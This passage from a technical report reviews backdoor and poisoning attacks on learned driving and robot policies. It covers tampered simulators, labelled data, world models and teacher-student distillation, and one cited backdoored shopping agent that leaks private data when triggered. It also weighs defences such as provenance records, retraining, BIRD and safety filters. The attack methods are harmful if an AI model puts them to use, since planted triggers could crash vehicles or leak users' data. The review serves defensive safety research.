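But Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based. Engineers can't verify a learned judgement of risk by hand, as they can a braking-distance formula. A learned checker may recognise hazards that no formula covers, but it will also make mistakes, so it too needs evidence that it is safe.

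The checking layer's value depends on how independent it is of the policy. In the earlier hypothetical, the company's policy proposes a fatal path once every 1,000 miles and the layer misses one such path in 100,000, so the fleet would follow a fatal path about once every 100 million miles. But if one per cent of the fatal paths the policy proposes arise because the sensors missed a pedestrian, and the layer uses the same sensor data, the layer will miss all of them. The fleet will then follow a fatal path about once every 100,000 miles.

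The main argument for a single end-to-end network, as Tesla describes its supervised software, is that separate modules lose information. A perception module that passes on only a pedestrian's position and speed may omit the glance over the shoulder that shows she is about to cross. Training the whole network together uses driving mistakes to correct how it interprets images. A rigid check can also overrule a sensible decision, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry.

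Waymo accepts part of this argument. It says it moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models so that data, rather than engineers' assumptions, would determine what matters. The remaining disagreement is whether separate software should be able to overrule the network. Tesla's "end-to-end" label doesn't rule out such software, because a single network's output can still pass through a filter. Tesla also expects drivers to step in when using its supervised product, a safeguard that driverless taxis lack.

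Kuutti and colleagues' policy shows that braking rules can check direct pedal commands using only the gap and the two cars' speeds. Direct steering commands are harder to check because, without a planned path, the filter must determine whether the car could still recover from whatever the network commands next.

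## Experiments on tampering with training

Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training so that a policy learns behaviour its developer does not want. The developer would probably notice if this simply made the car drive badly. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that occurs only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. It is harder to detect because the car drives normally until the trigger appears.

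Ordinary road testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. The earlier mileage calculation assumes that events happen by chance, but an attacker can choose when and where to produce the trigger. If the trigger never appears during testing, the test miles provide no evidence about how the car will respond to it.

Researchers usually judge a backdoor by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered situations in which the policy does what the attacker intended. The benign return is the reward the tampered policy earns when no trigger is present. The attacker wants a high success rate and a benign return close to that of an untampered policy.

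### What an attacker can reach

An attacker who can change the rewards during training can reward a chosen action whenever the trigger appears. This usually requires access to the developer's training code or computers. Access to recorded data is easier to imagine, because developers often pay outside companies to label their recordings, and someone at such a company could alter them before training starts.

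An attacker can also target the simulator. Its makers control how the simulated world responds to the policy, even if the developer calculates the rewards separately. Finally, someone who supplies a trained network can retrain it before handing over the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This kind of tampering is possible even if the developer's own data, rewards and simulator are all sound.

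### An early attack on a learned cruise controller

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, tampered with a policy designed to smooth out traffic waves, like the CIRCLES cruise controllers. They simulated 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring road, with a policy trained with DDPG controlling one car's acceleration. The untampered policy removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

The attacker in this study has the trained policy and genuine driving data, retrains the policy to add a backdoor, and gives the altered version to the user. The attacker later drives a car near the victim's and activates the backdoor.

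In one attack, the policy braked and then accelerated at the wrong moments. The waves returned, and some vehicles came to a complete stop. The other attack imitated insurance fraud by making the policy drive into the back of the attacker's car. It caused a crash in all 20 simulated runs, each with different starting conditions. In one example, the untampered policy braked at 2.98 m/s², while the tampered one accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and hit the car ahead about a second later.

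An acceleration of 0.78 m/s² is gentle and was dangerous only in relation to the car ahead, so a check that flagged only extreme commands would have missed it.

Without the trigger, the tampered policy earned an average reward of 468.2, against 469.2 for the untampered one. Across the study, tampering lowered the reward in normal driving by at most 1 per cent. However, the reward measured only how fast and how steadily traffic moved on a ring road where cars travelled at about 4 m/s, so it would not have reflected many of the faults that matter on a real road.

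### Tampering with recorded driving

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, studied policies that learned offline, from recorded drives, to command steering and throttle directly. They assumed that the attacker works for an outside labelling company and can alter the recorded actions and rewards, but doesn't know which training algorithm the developer will use.

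The attacker later activated the backdoor through the behaviour of nearby vehicles. The planted response was a sudden left turn or sudden braking. All the driving took place in MetaDrive, a simulator that gave the policies processed information about their surroundings instead of raw camera images.

The researchers attacked five kinds of learner. Their main comparison covers one that imitated the recorded actions and two offline reinforcement-learning methods, BCQ and COptiDICE. A run counted as failed if the car did not reach its destination safely. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

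| Learner and map | Normal reward, untampered | Normal reward, tampered | Failed runs, untampered (%) | Failed runs, tampered, no trigger (%) | Failed runs, tampered, with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, easy | 211 | 95 | 21 | 33 | 90 |
| Imitation, medium | 180 | 184 | 42 | 45 | 71 |
| Imitation, hard | 208 | 219 | 25 | 35 | 31 |
| BCQ, easy | 391 | 391 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| BCQ, medium | 257 | 241 | 22 | 28 | 83 |
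| BCQ, hard | 242 | 220 | 0 | 37 | 78 |
| COptiDICE, easy | 388 | 368 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| COptiDICE, medium | 319 | 310 | 23 | 15 | 100 |
| COptiDICE, hard | 267 | 265 | 18 | 33 | 100 |

The attack worked best on COptiDICE, which failed every triggered run while losing at most about 5 per cent of its normal reward. It worked less well on the imitation-trained policy. On the easy map, that policy's normal reward fell by more than half, which a developer would probably notice. On the hard map, the trigger made the car stray much further from the untampered policy's path and cut its reward by about 12 per cent, but did not make it fail more often.

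A developer who looked only at average reward could also miss a large fall in safety. After tampering, BCQ's normal reward on the hard map fell by only 9 per cent, but its failure rate without any trigger rose from zero to 37 per cent. The untampered figure of zero may be unreliable, because the same method failed 22 per cent of runs on the easier, medium map.

Backdoors can also activate by accident. In an early version of the attack, the tampered policies failed in 78 to 100 per cent of runs in which the traffic merely resembled the trigger. The researchers reduced this to about 10 per cent on the two harder maps. Some accidental activation is to be expected, because a policy whose output changes gradually with its input will respond similarly to similar situations. This might help a tester discover a backdoor, but it could also cause a crash without an attacker deliberately triggering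 it.

Chen and colleagues say that poisoning has equivalent effects on policies that learn by driving, but these experiments tested only offline training. The difference could matter because an altered recording can show a high reward for a sudden left turn, whereas a policy that tries the turn in an untampered simulator is trained on the resulting crash.

### Tampering through the simulator

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, examined an attacker who builds and releases a simulator but has no control over the training code of the developer who uses it. Many simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's own software calculates the reward. The attacker therefore can't observe or change the rewards.

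Earlier attacks needed both abilities. The researchers compared their method, Daze, with two of these attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, on policies trained with PPO. The continuous tasks included three standard problems in the MuJoCo physics simulator: making a two-legged body run (Half Cheetah), making a one-legged body hop (Hopper), and moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher). The discrete tasks were Atari games, in which the policy chooses from a short list of moves.

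| Task | Type of action | Daze success (%) | TrojDRL success (%) | SleeperNets success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | Continuous | 92.4 | 20.3 | 3.3 |
| Hopper | Continuous | 94.1 | 25.6 | 7.5 |
| Reacher | Continuous | 98.5 | 65.5 | 0.0 |
| Robot at an intersection, simulated | Continuous | 92.3 | 65.5 | 99.8 |
| Robot waiter, simulated | Continuous | 93.2 | 5.4 | 74.5 |
| Q*bert | Discrete | 99.3 | 88.2 | 100 |
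| Frogger | Discrete | 99.9 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Pacman | Discrete | 99.4 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Breakout | Discrete | 97.6 | 98.5 | 100 |

The reward-based attacks succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of triggered states in the games, but in only 0 to 66 per cent on the three MuJoCo tasks. Daze reached 92 to 98 per cent on those tasks without access to rewards. A third reward-based attack, Q-Incept, reached at least 99 per cent in every game. The researchers did not test it on continuous tasks because it works by picking the best entry from a list.

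Daze also did little harm to normal performance on the MuJoCo tasks. On Half Cheetah, the tampered policies scored 1,628 on average, compared with 1,736 for untampered ones, a difference of about one standard deviation. TrojDRL reduced the score to 604, a drop that a developer would probably have noticed. Daze succeeded even more often against TD3, the variant of DDPG that Ivanov and colleagues used for their racing car, with success rates between 99.5 and 100 per cent.

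The paper proves that the policy that earns the most reward in the tampered simulator also performs the original task as well as possible and takes the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger appears. This helps explain the results, because a training algorithm that works properly will move the policy towards the backdoor. The proof assumes that acting at random is never the best strategy, which is a safe assumption for driving. But it applies to an ideal policy, and trained networks are not ideal, so the experiments are still needed to show how often the attack works.

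The comparison favours Daze in two ways. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues, who adapted them to continuous actions, acknowledge that other adaptations might work better. Daze also disturbed more training steps in total than the other attacks, although the researchers found that letting those attacks disturb more steps did not improve their results.

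On the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was an artificial signal added directly to the policy's input, which nobody could produce from the roadside. The two robot tasks used depth-camera images and a physical trigger, and the contrast was weaker there. SleeperNets reached 99.8 per cent at the intersection, more than Daze. Its average normal reward fell from 238 to 159, but results varied so much between training runs that some of its policies may have kept their normal performance.

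### From the simulator to small robots

Rathbun and colleagues then took policies they had tampered with using Daze and ran them on real robots. In the intersection task, a small wheeled robot had to wait for another robot to cross before it went ahead. The policy set the target speed of each wheel. The robot waited and crossed safely unless the trigger was present, in which case it accelerated and hit the other robot. In one recorded run, it began to stop, then detected the trigger and drove on.

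The second robot carried a ball on a plate to a table. When the trigger appeared, the robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

These runs show that a backdoor planted in a simulator can survive the move to a real machine with noisier sensors, but not how often it does. The success rates of 92 and 93 per cent for the robot tasks come from simulation, and the evidence from the real robots consists of demonstrations. The researchers also built the simulated rooms to match the real ones closely and surrounded both with plain walls. On a road, changing light and unfamiliar backgrounds could make a trigger harder to recognise.

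### How close is close enough?

With a list of actions, an attack either produces the chosen action or it doesn't. A continuous policy will almost never output exactly the intended number, so researchers have to decide how close counts as success. Rathbun and colleagues define the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\Big(\max_i |a_i - a_i^{+}| \le \tau\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is each number the policy outputs when the trigger is present, $a_i^{+}$ is the attacker's target for that number, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. They set $\tau$ to 0.2. On the robots, where each output ranges from −1 to 1, this is a tenth of the range.

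Suppose a policy's steering output of −1 to 1 turns a car's front wheels from 30 degrees one way to 30 degrees the other. A tolerance of 0.2 then equals six degrees. If the attacker wants ten degrees of left steering and the policy outputs three, it misses the target by seven degrees, and the researchers' measure counts the attack as a failure. But at 10 m/s, three degrees would still move the car in the earlier bicycle example 0.93 metres sideways in one second, just enough to reach the lane line.

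A high attack success rate can also be misleading. A rate of 92 per cent applies to single decisions. If a car makes ten decisions a second and the attack succeeds or fails on each independently, it will succeed on all ten only 43 per cent of the time. The car would still swerve if one attempt failed, because nine wrong steering commands out of ten are easily enough. The danger depends on where the car ends up, and the failed runs in Chen and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring that.

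Continuous action also makes the target harder to find during training. A policy that chooses at random among five manoeuvres picks the attacker's choice one time in five. If it outputs random values for steering and acceleration, and the target is at the end of both ranges, both values fall within 0.2 of the target only one time in a hundred. For the six joints of Half Cheetah, the chance is one in a million. Policies don't explore quite this evenly, but they still hit the target less often with each additional number they output.

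TrojDRL's results on the MuJoCo tasks fit this explanation. It succeeded in 66 per cent of triggered states on Reacher, which has two joints, 26 per cent on Hopper, which has three, and 20 per cent on Half Cheetah. SleeperNets' results don't fit it, and neither does TrojDRL's 5 per cent success rate on the robot waiter, which has only two outputs. If the explanation is even partly right, it is a concern for cars, because a policy that commands only steering and throttle has few outputs.

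Every continuous target in these experiments was also at the end of its range, such as full acceleration. Seyde and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often pushes policies to those extremes even without an attack. The experiments don't show how accurately an attacker could plant a moderate command, such as four degrees of steering.

### Different results for the same attack

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, found that reward-based attacks can work well on continuous tasks. Their attacker can alter the policy's observations and its stored training experience, including the rewards. UNIDOOR monitors training progress and adapts the attack to the task. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks, covering both discrete and continuous actions.

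They also tested TrojDRL's reward rule in another physics simulator, PyBullet, on three tasks with the same names as those in the MuJoCo experiments. Normal performance here is scored on a scale set for each task, where 100 per cent is roughly what an untampered policy achieves.

| Task | TrojDRL success in MuJoCo (%) | TrojDRL success in PyBullet (%) | TrojDRL normal performance in PyBullet (%) | UNIDOOR success in PyBullet (%) | UNIDOOR normal performance in PyBullet (%) |
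|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 20.3 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 97.0 | 84.4 |
| Hopper | 25.6 | 99.5 | 44.2 | 84.6 | 81.9 |
| Reacher | 65.5 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |

Success rates were higher in PyBullet than in MuJoCo even though the standard for success was stricter. In PyBullet, Ma and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.05 and measured the straight-line distance between the whole action and the target. For a policy with two outputs, the region that counts as success is about 20 times smaller than in the MuJoCo experiments.

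The two versions of TrojDRL were different attacks, however. Ma and colleagues borrowed only its reward rule, and they argue that attacks on continuous actions often fail because the target action is so rare in training. The simulators and target actions may also have differed. Of three other reward rules they tested in PyBullet, two succeeded at most 18 per cent of the time, and the third succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time but badly damaged normal performance.

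The gap between success rates of 88 to 100 per cent on discrete tasks and 0 to 66 per cent on continuous ones therefore doesn't show that reward-based attacks are generally less effective on continuous tasks. Continuous action made it harder to plant a backdoor without damaging normal performance, but UNIDOOR and Daze largely overcame that difficulty. UNIDOOR's success rates on the three PyBullet tasks, 85 to 98 per cent, were similar to its 89 and 98 per cent on Acrobot and CartPole, simple swinging and balancing tasks with discrete actions.

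Ma and colleagues also tried adding backdoors to policies that were already trained, as someone might do with a policy downloaded from a sharing site. Across six tasks, the attack's average success rate was 74.5 per cent, about ten percentage points lower than when they tampered from the start of training. On Bipedal Walker, a walking task with continuous actions, the rate fell from 89 to 33 per cent. Normal performance stayed close to that of an untampered policy, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect the policies in which the attack worked.

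A single planted action can do serious damage if the trigger persists. In a simulated moon landing, a backdoor that kept firing the main engine made every landing fail. The average score fell from 238 to −859, far below a random policy's. In closed-loop control, each repetition takes the vehicle further from any state from which it could recover.

### Trials on a robot with two kinds of sensor

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured success rates on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its policy took in camera images and distances from a laser scanner and output continuous movement commands. The researchers trained the policy in simulation and then tested it on the robot indoors.

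The attacker can place something in front of the camera but can't control the laser readings, so the policy receives the same trigger with different distance readings each time. The researchers argue that this makes earlier attacks unreliable on real robots. Their method, DGBA, is meant to handle this variation. A trial counted as a success if the robot observed the trigger and then carried out the planted behaviour, such as turning right or driving towards an obstacle.

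| Attack | Success, PPO policy (%) | Goal reached without trigger, PPO (%) | Success, TRPO policy (%) | Goal reached without trigger, TRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 91.1 | not applicable | 93.4 |
| TrojDRL | 34.5 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 82.5 |
| BadRL | 57.0 | 87.3 | 46.5 | 88.2 |
| SleeperNets | 21.3 | 88.7 | 11.9 | 87.9 |
| DGBA | 83.5 | 89.1 | 76.3 | 90.7 |

TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO, and BadRL is another reward-based attack. DGBA was the most successful attack on both kinds of policy, and it lowered the robot's rate of reaching its goal by less than three percentage points.

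These percentages aren't directly comparable with Daze's. Huang and colleagues judged whole trials by what the robot did, so a command far from the target value could still count as a success if the robot turned the right way. But every success had to happen on a real machine. The setting matters a lot, since the SleeperNets attack succeeded every time in Atari games but in at most about a fifth of trials on this robot.

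It is also not entirely clear what access this attack requires. The researchers say that their attacker can alter only a small share of the training images and can't change the rewards or the policy's design. But their method retrains the policy towards the planted behaviour, using the training algorithm's calculations to do so. An attacker who could only alter images doesn't appear to have enough access to carry out the attack as described.

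More sensors may make attacks harder, but DGBA's results suggest that adding a laser scanner isn't enough to prevent a backdoor. A car differs from these robots in many other ways. Both robot studies shrank their images to 84 by 84 pixels, and the robots moved slowly through simple indoor spaces. Neither study tested a policy that outputs a planned path for a separate controller to follow.

Of the five studies, two used simulated cars, one used games and simulated machines, and two included small robots. None used a road vehicle, so the studies don't show whether any production car has a backdoor.

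## How tampering could reach vehicles on the road, and what would stop it

A backdoor planted in a simulator can reach customers' cars only if it lasts through every stage of development. In a system like DriveZero, the developer trains a teacher in the simulator and uses it to train a camera-based student. The developer may then train the student further, shrink it to fit the car's computer, test it and send it to the fleet as an update. Researchers have tested some of these stages separately, mostly on language models and robot arms, so any conclusion about the whole path is an inference.

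### Entry through data, simulators and world models

Outside companies already handle much of the data. Chen and colleagues point out that Scale AI is credited with labelling the driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet, and that BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk. This makes the attacker they describe plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has altered those labels.

Developers who train without recorded driving, as in *TerraTransfer++*, avoid that risk but depend more on the simulator. A tampered simulator has to alter only a small share of training steps. In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments on the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger appeared in 1 per cent of steps. On Hopper, the simulator replaced the policy's actions with random ones in another 0.3 per cent.

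An attacker can also tamper with a world model. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) altered one that predicts the next few camera frames for VaVAM, a path planner that Da Col and colleagues also tested. They added an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet to the earlier frames of 5 per cent of the training clips and left the later frames unchanged, so the model learned to predict that such riders vanish. They then trained the planner on unaltered human drives. In test clips where the rider appeared and the car should have slowed or stopped, the planner kept going or accelerated 90.3 per cent of the time. Without the rider, the system performed about as well as an untampered one.

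These were short recorded clips, so the planner never had to react as the rider came closer. The risk may be more direct when developers use a world model as the training simulator, as Momenta describes doing for R7. If a simulated rider vanishes before the car reaches him, the policy loses no reward for failing to brake.

### From the teacher to the student

DriveZero's teacher receives no images, so a sticker on a road sign can't act as a trigger for it. The trigger would have to be something in the traffic or the map, such as two cars overtaking at once, and the student would have to detect the same thing through its cameras.

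The student also has to encounter the trigger during training. *DriveZero* trains its student on recorded scenes, so the trigger would have to appear in them, either by chance or because someone put it there. In the systems built by Da Col and colleagues and by Rowe and colleagues, the student instead learns from states it reaches by driving.

The equivalent method for language models, on-policy distillation, passes on backdoors unusually well. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in teacher models, then trained student models to match the teachers' word probabilities on answers the students wrote themselves. When 2 per cent of the prompts contained the trigger, one student produced the planted behaviour in 89.2 per cent of triggered tests, compared with 53 to 62 per cent for three methods that used fixed answers.

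Fu and colleagues also removed every harmful answer from the student's training, but the student still learned the backdoor. The teacher's word probabilities differed between prompts with and without the trigger, and that difference was enough to transfer the backdoor. When the researchers averaged out the difference, the transfer almost disappeared.

Training a student model on answers recorded in advance offers only partial protection. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) found that a backdoor in a vision-language model could still pass to a student this way, though it became active later in training. An untampered teacher may not be enough either. In two of the three model families in *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), students learned the backdoor almost as well from training examples containing the trigger as from a tampered teacher.

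Evidence from reinforcement-learned policies is older and less direct. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) found that students that generated their own experience matched their teachers better in rarely visited states and recovered the teacher's full performance in about a third as many steps. A method that copies rare behaviour well would presumably copy a backdoor too, but the experiment did not include one.

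Two features of DriveZero might weaken a backdoor at this stage. The student copies a path of 20 steps rather than a single command, and limits restrict how sharply the teacher can brake. If the teacher braked as sharply as it could for one decision and then eased off, it would lose only about 0.4 m/s, which would barely change the path. The planted response would have to last for several decisions to change the path more.

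The component that chooses among the student's 64 paths could also help, because the Xiaomi team trained it to predict benchmark scores rather than to copy the teacher's preferences. For the car to follow a planted path into another car, the student would have to propose that path and the component would have to score it highest. Nobody has reported testing either barrier against a backdoor, and a planted path that only slowed the car could get past both.

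### Why further training may leave a backdoor in place

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by following an estimate of this kind:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \text{training}}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The average covers only states that the policy visits during training. If none of them contains the trigger, nothing in the average corrects the planted response. It can still change by accident, because the same weights also handle ordinary driving.

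In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training would remove a backdoor from a language model that handled tasks for simulated shop customers. When triggered, the backdoor made the model send private information to an outside server. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on 200 tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing them. Its task success rate rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. A developer who checked only task success would have thought the training had gone well and missed the backdoor.

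Driving differs in two ways that could help the developer. Sending the information did not stop the model from finishing its task, so the reward did not discourage it, but a planted swerve would usually cause a crash and a large penalty if the trigger came up in training. Driving policies such as CLEAR's also train for much longer, which gives accidental changes more time to weaken a backdoor.

Partial weakening may not be enough, however, because even a few degrees of planted steering can take a car out of its lane.

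Robot arms provide closer evidence because their policies also output continuous movements. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in vision-language-action models and then trained the models further on untampered demonstrations. After that training, three existing attacks succeeded on average only 8 to 32 per cent of the time. The researchers' own attack, designed to survive further training, still succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time in the same simulated tasks and 79.8 per cent of the time on a real robot arm.

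The difference was that they put the backdoor only in the parts that process images and language, because further training changed those parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs movements. Shi and colleagues froze CLEAR's image encoder and language model during reinforcement learning, so a backdoor in either would have stayed unchanged. The small added policy might still have learned to correct its effects.

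Zhou and colleagues base their measure on how much the trigger reduces task success, which shows that the robot fails but not that it makes a particular movement. Their robots also learned from demonstrations rather than rewards.

Other results fall between these extremes. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), 5,000 steps of training on clean data reduced a robot backdoor's success rate from 86.4 to 73.4 per cent. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), established attacks on language models lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of training. Further training often weakens a backdoor, but a developer can't rely on it to remove one.

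### Compression and release tests

Developers can shrink a network by distilling it into a smaller one, storing its weights with fewer digits, or removing weights that seem to do little. There is little direct evidence on how the last two methods affect backdoors in driving policies. Storing fewer digits changes the network's output slightly for all inputs, and a developer will accept this only if normal driving stays nearly the same. A backdoor that makes the vehicle brake fully would probably still work after such a small change.

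Removing weights might be more effective, because the neurons that respond to the trigger may be inactive in ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues describe a defence from image recognition that removes inactive neurons and retrains the rest, but they note that it also reduces normal performance.

The compressed policy then goes through release tests, which mostly measure how well it drives. A tampered policy can pass these tests because the attacker aimed for a high benign return.

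Random test scenes may also never contain the trigger. If it occurs by chance in one scene in a million, a test of 100,000 scenes has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Testers can't rely on looking for strange scenes, either. Wang and colleagues measured how unusual their trigger for causing congestion was compared with ordinary combinations of speed and distance. It scored 15.5, well below the threshold of 27.0 for the most unusual 1 per cent of normal data.

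Even if the trigger appears, one crash may not attract attention, since Da Col and colleagues' students often committed infractions without any tampering. To trace the crash to the trigger, an engineer would have to replay it, changing one thing at a time, and find that the car drives safely when, for instance, only one of the two overtaking cars is present.

### Checking where the model came from

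A provenance record lists the source of every dataset, simulator and set of weights, and everyone who changed them. It usually includes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer can use the record to detect a file that someone swapped after approval, but not one that was tampered with before the developer received it. If a developer later discovers a backdoor, the record shows which other models used the same source.

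Automatic screening of training data is unreliable. Boisvert and colleagues ran their altered training examples through four models designed to flag harmful content. When the attacker had altered the data directly, the best model detected less than 8 per cent of the bad examples. When the attacker had planted instructions in web pages that a teacher model visited, one screening model detected 69.3 per cent but missed more than 370 examples. In an earlier test, 225 had been enough to start producing the backdoor. These models detect harmful text, so a developer would need different tools to screen steering commands.

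Rathbun and colleagues recommend code review as the immediate precaution against a tampered simulator. This requires access to the source code, either from an open project or from the developer's own team. They acknowledge that a reviewer could miss the attack, because training normally involves deliberately varying the simulated conditions, and the tampering can look similar.

A developer could also test the simulator by logging each steering command, predicting the resulting movement with a separate vehicle model and flagging large differences. This could expose Rathbun and colleagues' attack, which sometimes replaces the policy's action with a random one. For example, low grip wouldn't explain a sharp turn on a dry road when the policy had commanded straight ahead. The check would need testing, and it would miss attacks that don't interfere with the vehicle's movement.

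If training is reproducible, a second team can run the same code on the same data and get the same weights. A mismatch can reveal that someone altered the training computers or replaced the finished network. Repeating the DriveZero teacher's training would take about 2,000 processor-hours, which a carmaker could afford. But if the simulator contains the backdoor, the second run will reproduce it.

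Retraining in an independent simulator addresses that problem, provided the developer starts from new random weights. If the developer starts from the suspect policy, further training may not remove a backdoor. The simulators also have to be fully separate. DriveZero's simulator and the one behind TerraTransfer++ are different programs, but both use nuPlan's maps, so altered maps could affect both.

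The developer can then run the two policies side by side and search for scenes where they disagree. Small steering differences are normal between any two training runs, but a large difference, such as one policy braking where the other accelerates, as in Wang and colleagues' crash attack, deserves attention. The comparison can still reveal tampering only in scenes that contain the trigger or something close to it.

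### Finding and removing a backdoor

BIRD detects and removes backdoors in reinforcement-learned policies. It searches for an input pattern that could be the trigger, then retrains the policy to ignore it. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) compared it with other defences on Atari games. With the trigger present, policies repaired by BIRD averaged 404 points in Breakout, compared with 445 for the original policy in normal play. In Space Invaders, the figures were 653 and 722. The variation between rounds was much larger than either difference, so BIRD appears to have kept most of the normal performance.

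State sanitisation, which Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022, cleans the policy's input and leaves the policy unchanged. It learns which patterns normally occur from observations in a trigger-free environment, then removes everything else from the input before the policy receives it. This makes sense for an artificial mark in the corner of an image, but it is less suited to a trigger made of ordinary cars at ordinary distances, because each part of that trigger also occurs in normal traffic.

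Both methods require clean data, which a developer doesn't have if someone has tampered with the simulator. Recordings of real driving could supply some, but they don't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Rathbun and colleagues report that later attacks have defeated both methods.

Some detectors raise so many false alarms that a car that stopped for every one would hardly move. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity linked to recent changes in a model's weights. It caught every attack but flagged 97 per cent of harmless tasks in one benchmark and all of them in the other.

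*PolicyCleanse* (2022) addresses triggers more like those that could occur in traffic. It was designed for competitive games in which an opponent's moves activate the backdoor, and it uses reinforcement learning to search for those moves. A developer could train simulated cars to search for triggers, much as Feng, Sun and colleagues trained traffic to expose crashes. But *PolicyCleanse* acknowledges that an attacker who adapts to the method can make it less effective, and several cars can move in far more ways than one opponent in a game, which would make the search harder.

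Once a developer has found a trigger, removing the backdoor is easier. *TMT* (2026) runs a robot policy in matching scenes with and without the trigger and trains it to act in both as it does without the trigger. A developer could also intervene while a student model learns from a suspect teacher model. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) limited how strongly each comparison with the teacher could change a language model. This delayed the transfer of the backdoor, which helps only if training stops before the transfer happens.

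### What a safety filter would catch

A safety filter can stop some planted behaviour that every earlier test missed, because it doesn't need to find the trigger. The table shows what a filter can and can't do against Wang and colleagues' two attacks on the cruise controller. It applies the safe-distance rule from the earlier car-following example, assuming a 0.5-second reaction delay and that both cars can brake at 6 m/s².

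| | Crash attack | Congestion attack, first action | Congestion attack, second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tampered car (m/s) | 3.99 | 3.99 | 3.16 |
| Speed of the car ahead (m/s) | 2.23 | 3.64 | 2.19 |
| Gap (m) | 2.17 | 13.45 | 12.99 |
| Planted acceleration (m/s²) | 0.78 | −2.1 | 0.59 |
| Gap required for that action (m) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Filter's response | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it |

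In the crash attack, the filter would make the car brake at about 1.8 m/s² or more. In the congestion attack, the car brakes and then speeds up again five seconds later, with plenty of room both times. Each action is lawful and safe for the car that takes it, but together they brought back the traffic waves.

A monitor would have to assess several seconds of driving at once to catch this. It could compare the car's speed with the speed given by a simple car-following formula and flag repeated braking that the traffic doesn't explain. Some false alarms would be unavoidable, because a cautious policy may slow down for something the formula leaves out, such as a child near the kerb.

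Sudden braking is harder to block because most filters treat braking as the safe choice. Kuutti and colleagues' rules set only a minimum braking force, so they would not prevent a planted emergency stop. A filter could also check the car behind, but it can't forbid hard braking outright, since the policy may have detected a pedestrian that the filter missed.

Steering attacks are easier to catch if the policy outputs a planned path, because a filter can check the path before the car begins to turn and reject it if it crosses into oncoming traffic.

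The filter also has to be independent of the tampering. Shuai and colleagues' world model removed the rider from its prediction of the scene, so a filter using the same prediction would miss him too. A filter with its own laser scanner might still detect him. A learned checker trained in the tampered simulator could also contain the same backdoor as the policy.

### The same fault in every car

The developer sends the approved model to the fleet as an over-the-air update. Cybersecurity and update rules cover this step. A digital signature lets each car confirm that the file came from the developer and that nobody changed it on the way. It does not show that the network was sound when the developer signed it, so a model with an undiscovered backdoor would still have a valid signature.

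Many developers release an update to a few cars first. This limits the damage from faults that appear in everyday driving, but it offers little protection against a dormant backdoor, because those cars will drive normally until someone produces the trigger.

A knocked camera or a worn brake affects one car. If such faults occur independently and each car has a one-in-a-million chance of one in a given hour, the chance that two particular cars both develop one in that hour is one in a trillion. With a backdoor in the shared model, failures are no longer independent, because every car that detects the trigger may respond at the same time. A second computer in each car doesn't help if it runs a copy of the same model.

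The shared model could also make the congestion attack more serious. If several cars on a motorway ran the same model, the braking planted in one car could create the trigger for the next. No experiment has shown such a chain reaction, and whether one occurred would depend on how closely the traffic matched the trigger.

One advantage of sharing a model is that engineers who find the fault in one car know the others have it too. They can return the fleet to an earlier version, but that version may have come from the same tampered simulator or dataset. If no clean version exists, the developer has to switch off the learned driving function in every car. Customers with driver-assistance systems can still drive themselves, but robotaxis without manual controls have to be towed.

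## Building a safety case under current standards and law

Before a car with a learned controller goes on sale, its developer has to combine the evidence about the reward, the tests, the filter and the training into a safety case. Engineers start with a hazard, such as hitting the car ahead, and turn it into a measurable requirement, such as a minimum gap at each speed. They then collect evidence that the car meets the requirement and write down the assumptions behind that evidence. For example, a braking test on new tyres supports a claim about a customer's car only if that car's tyres grip about as well.

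### From hazard to deployment in six stages

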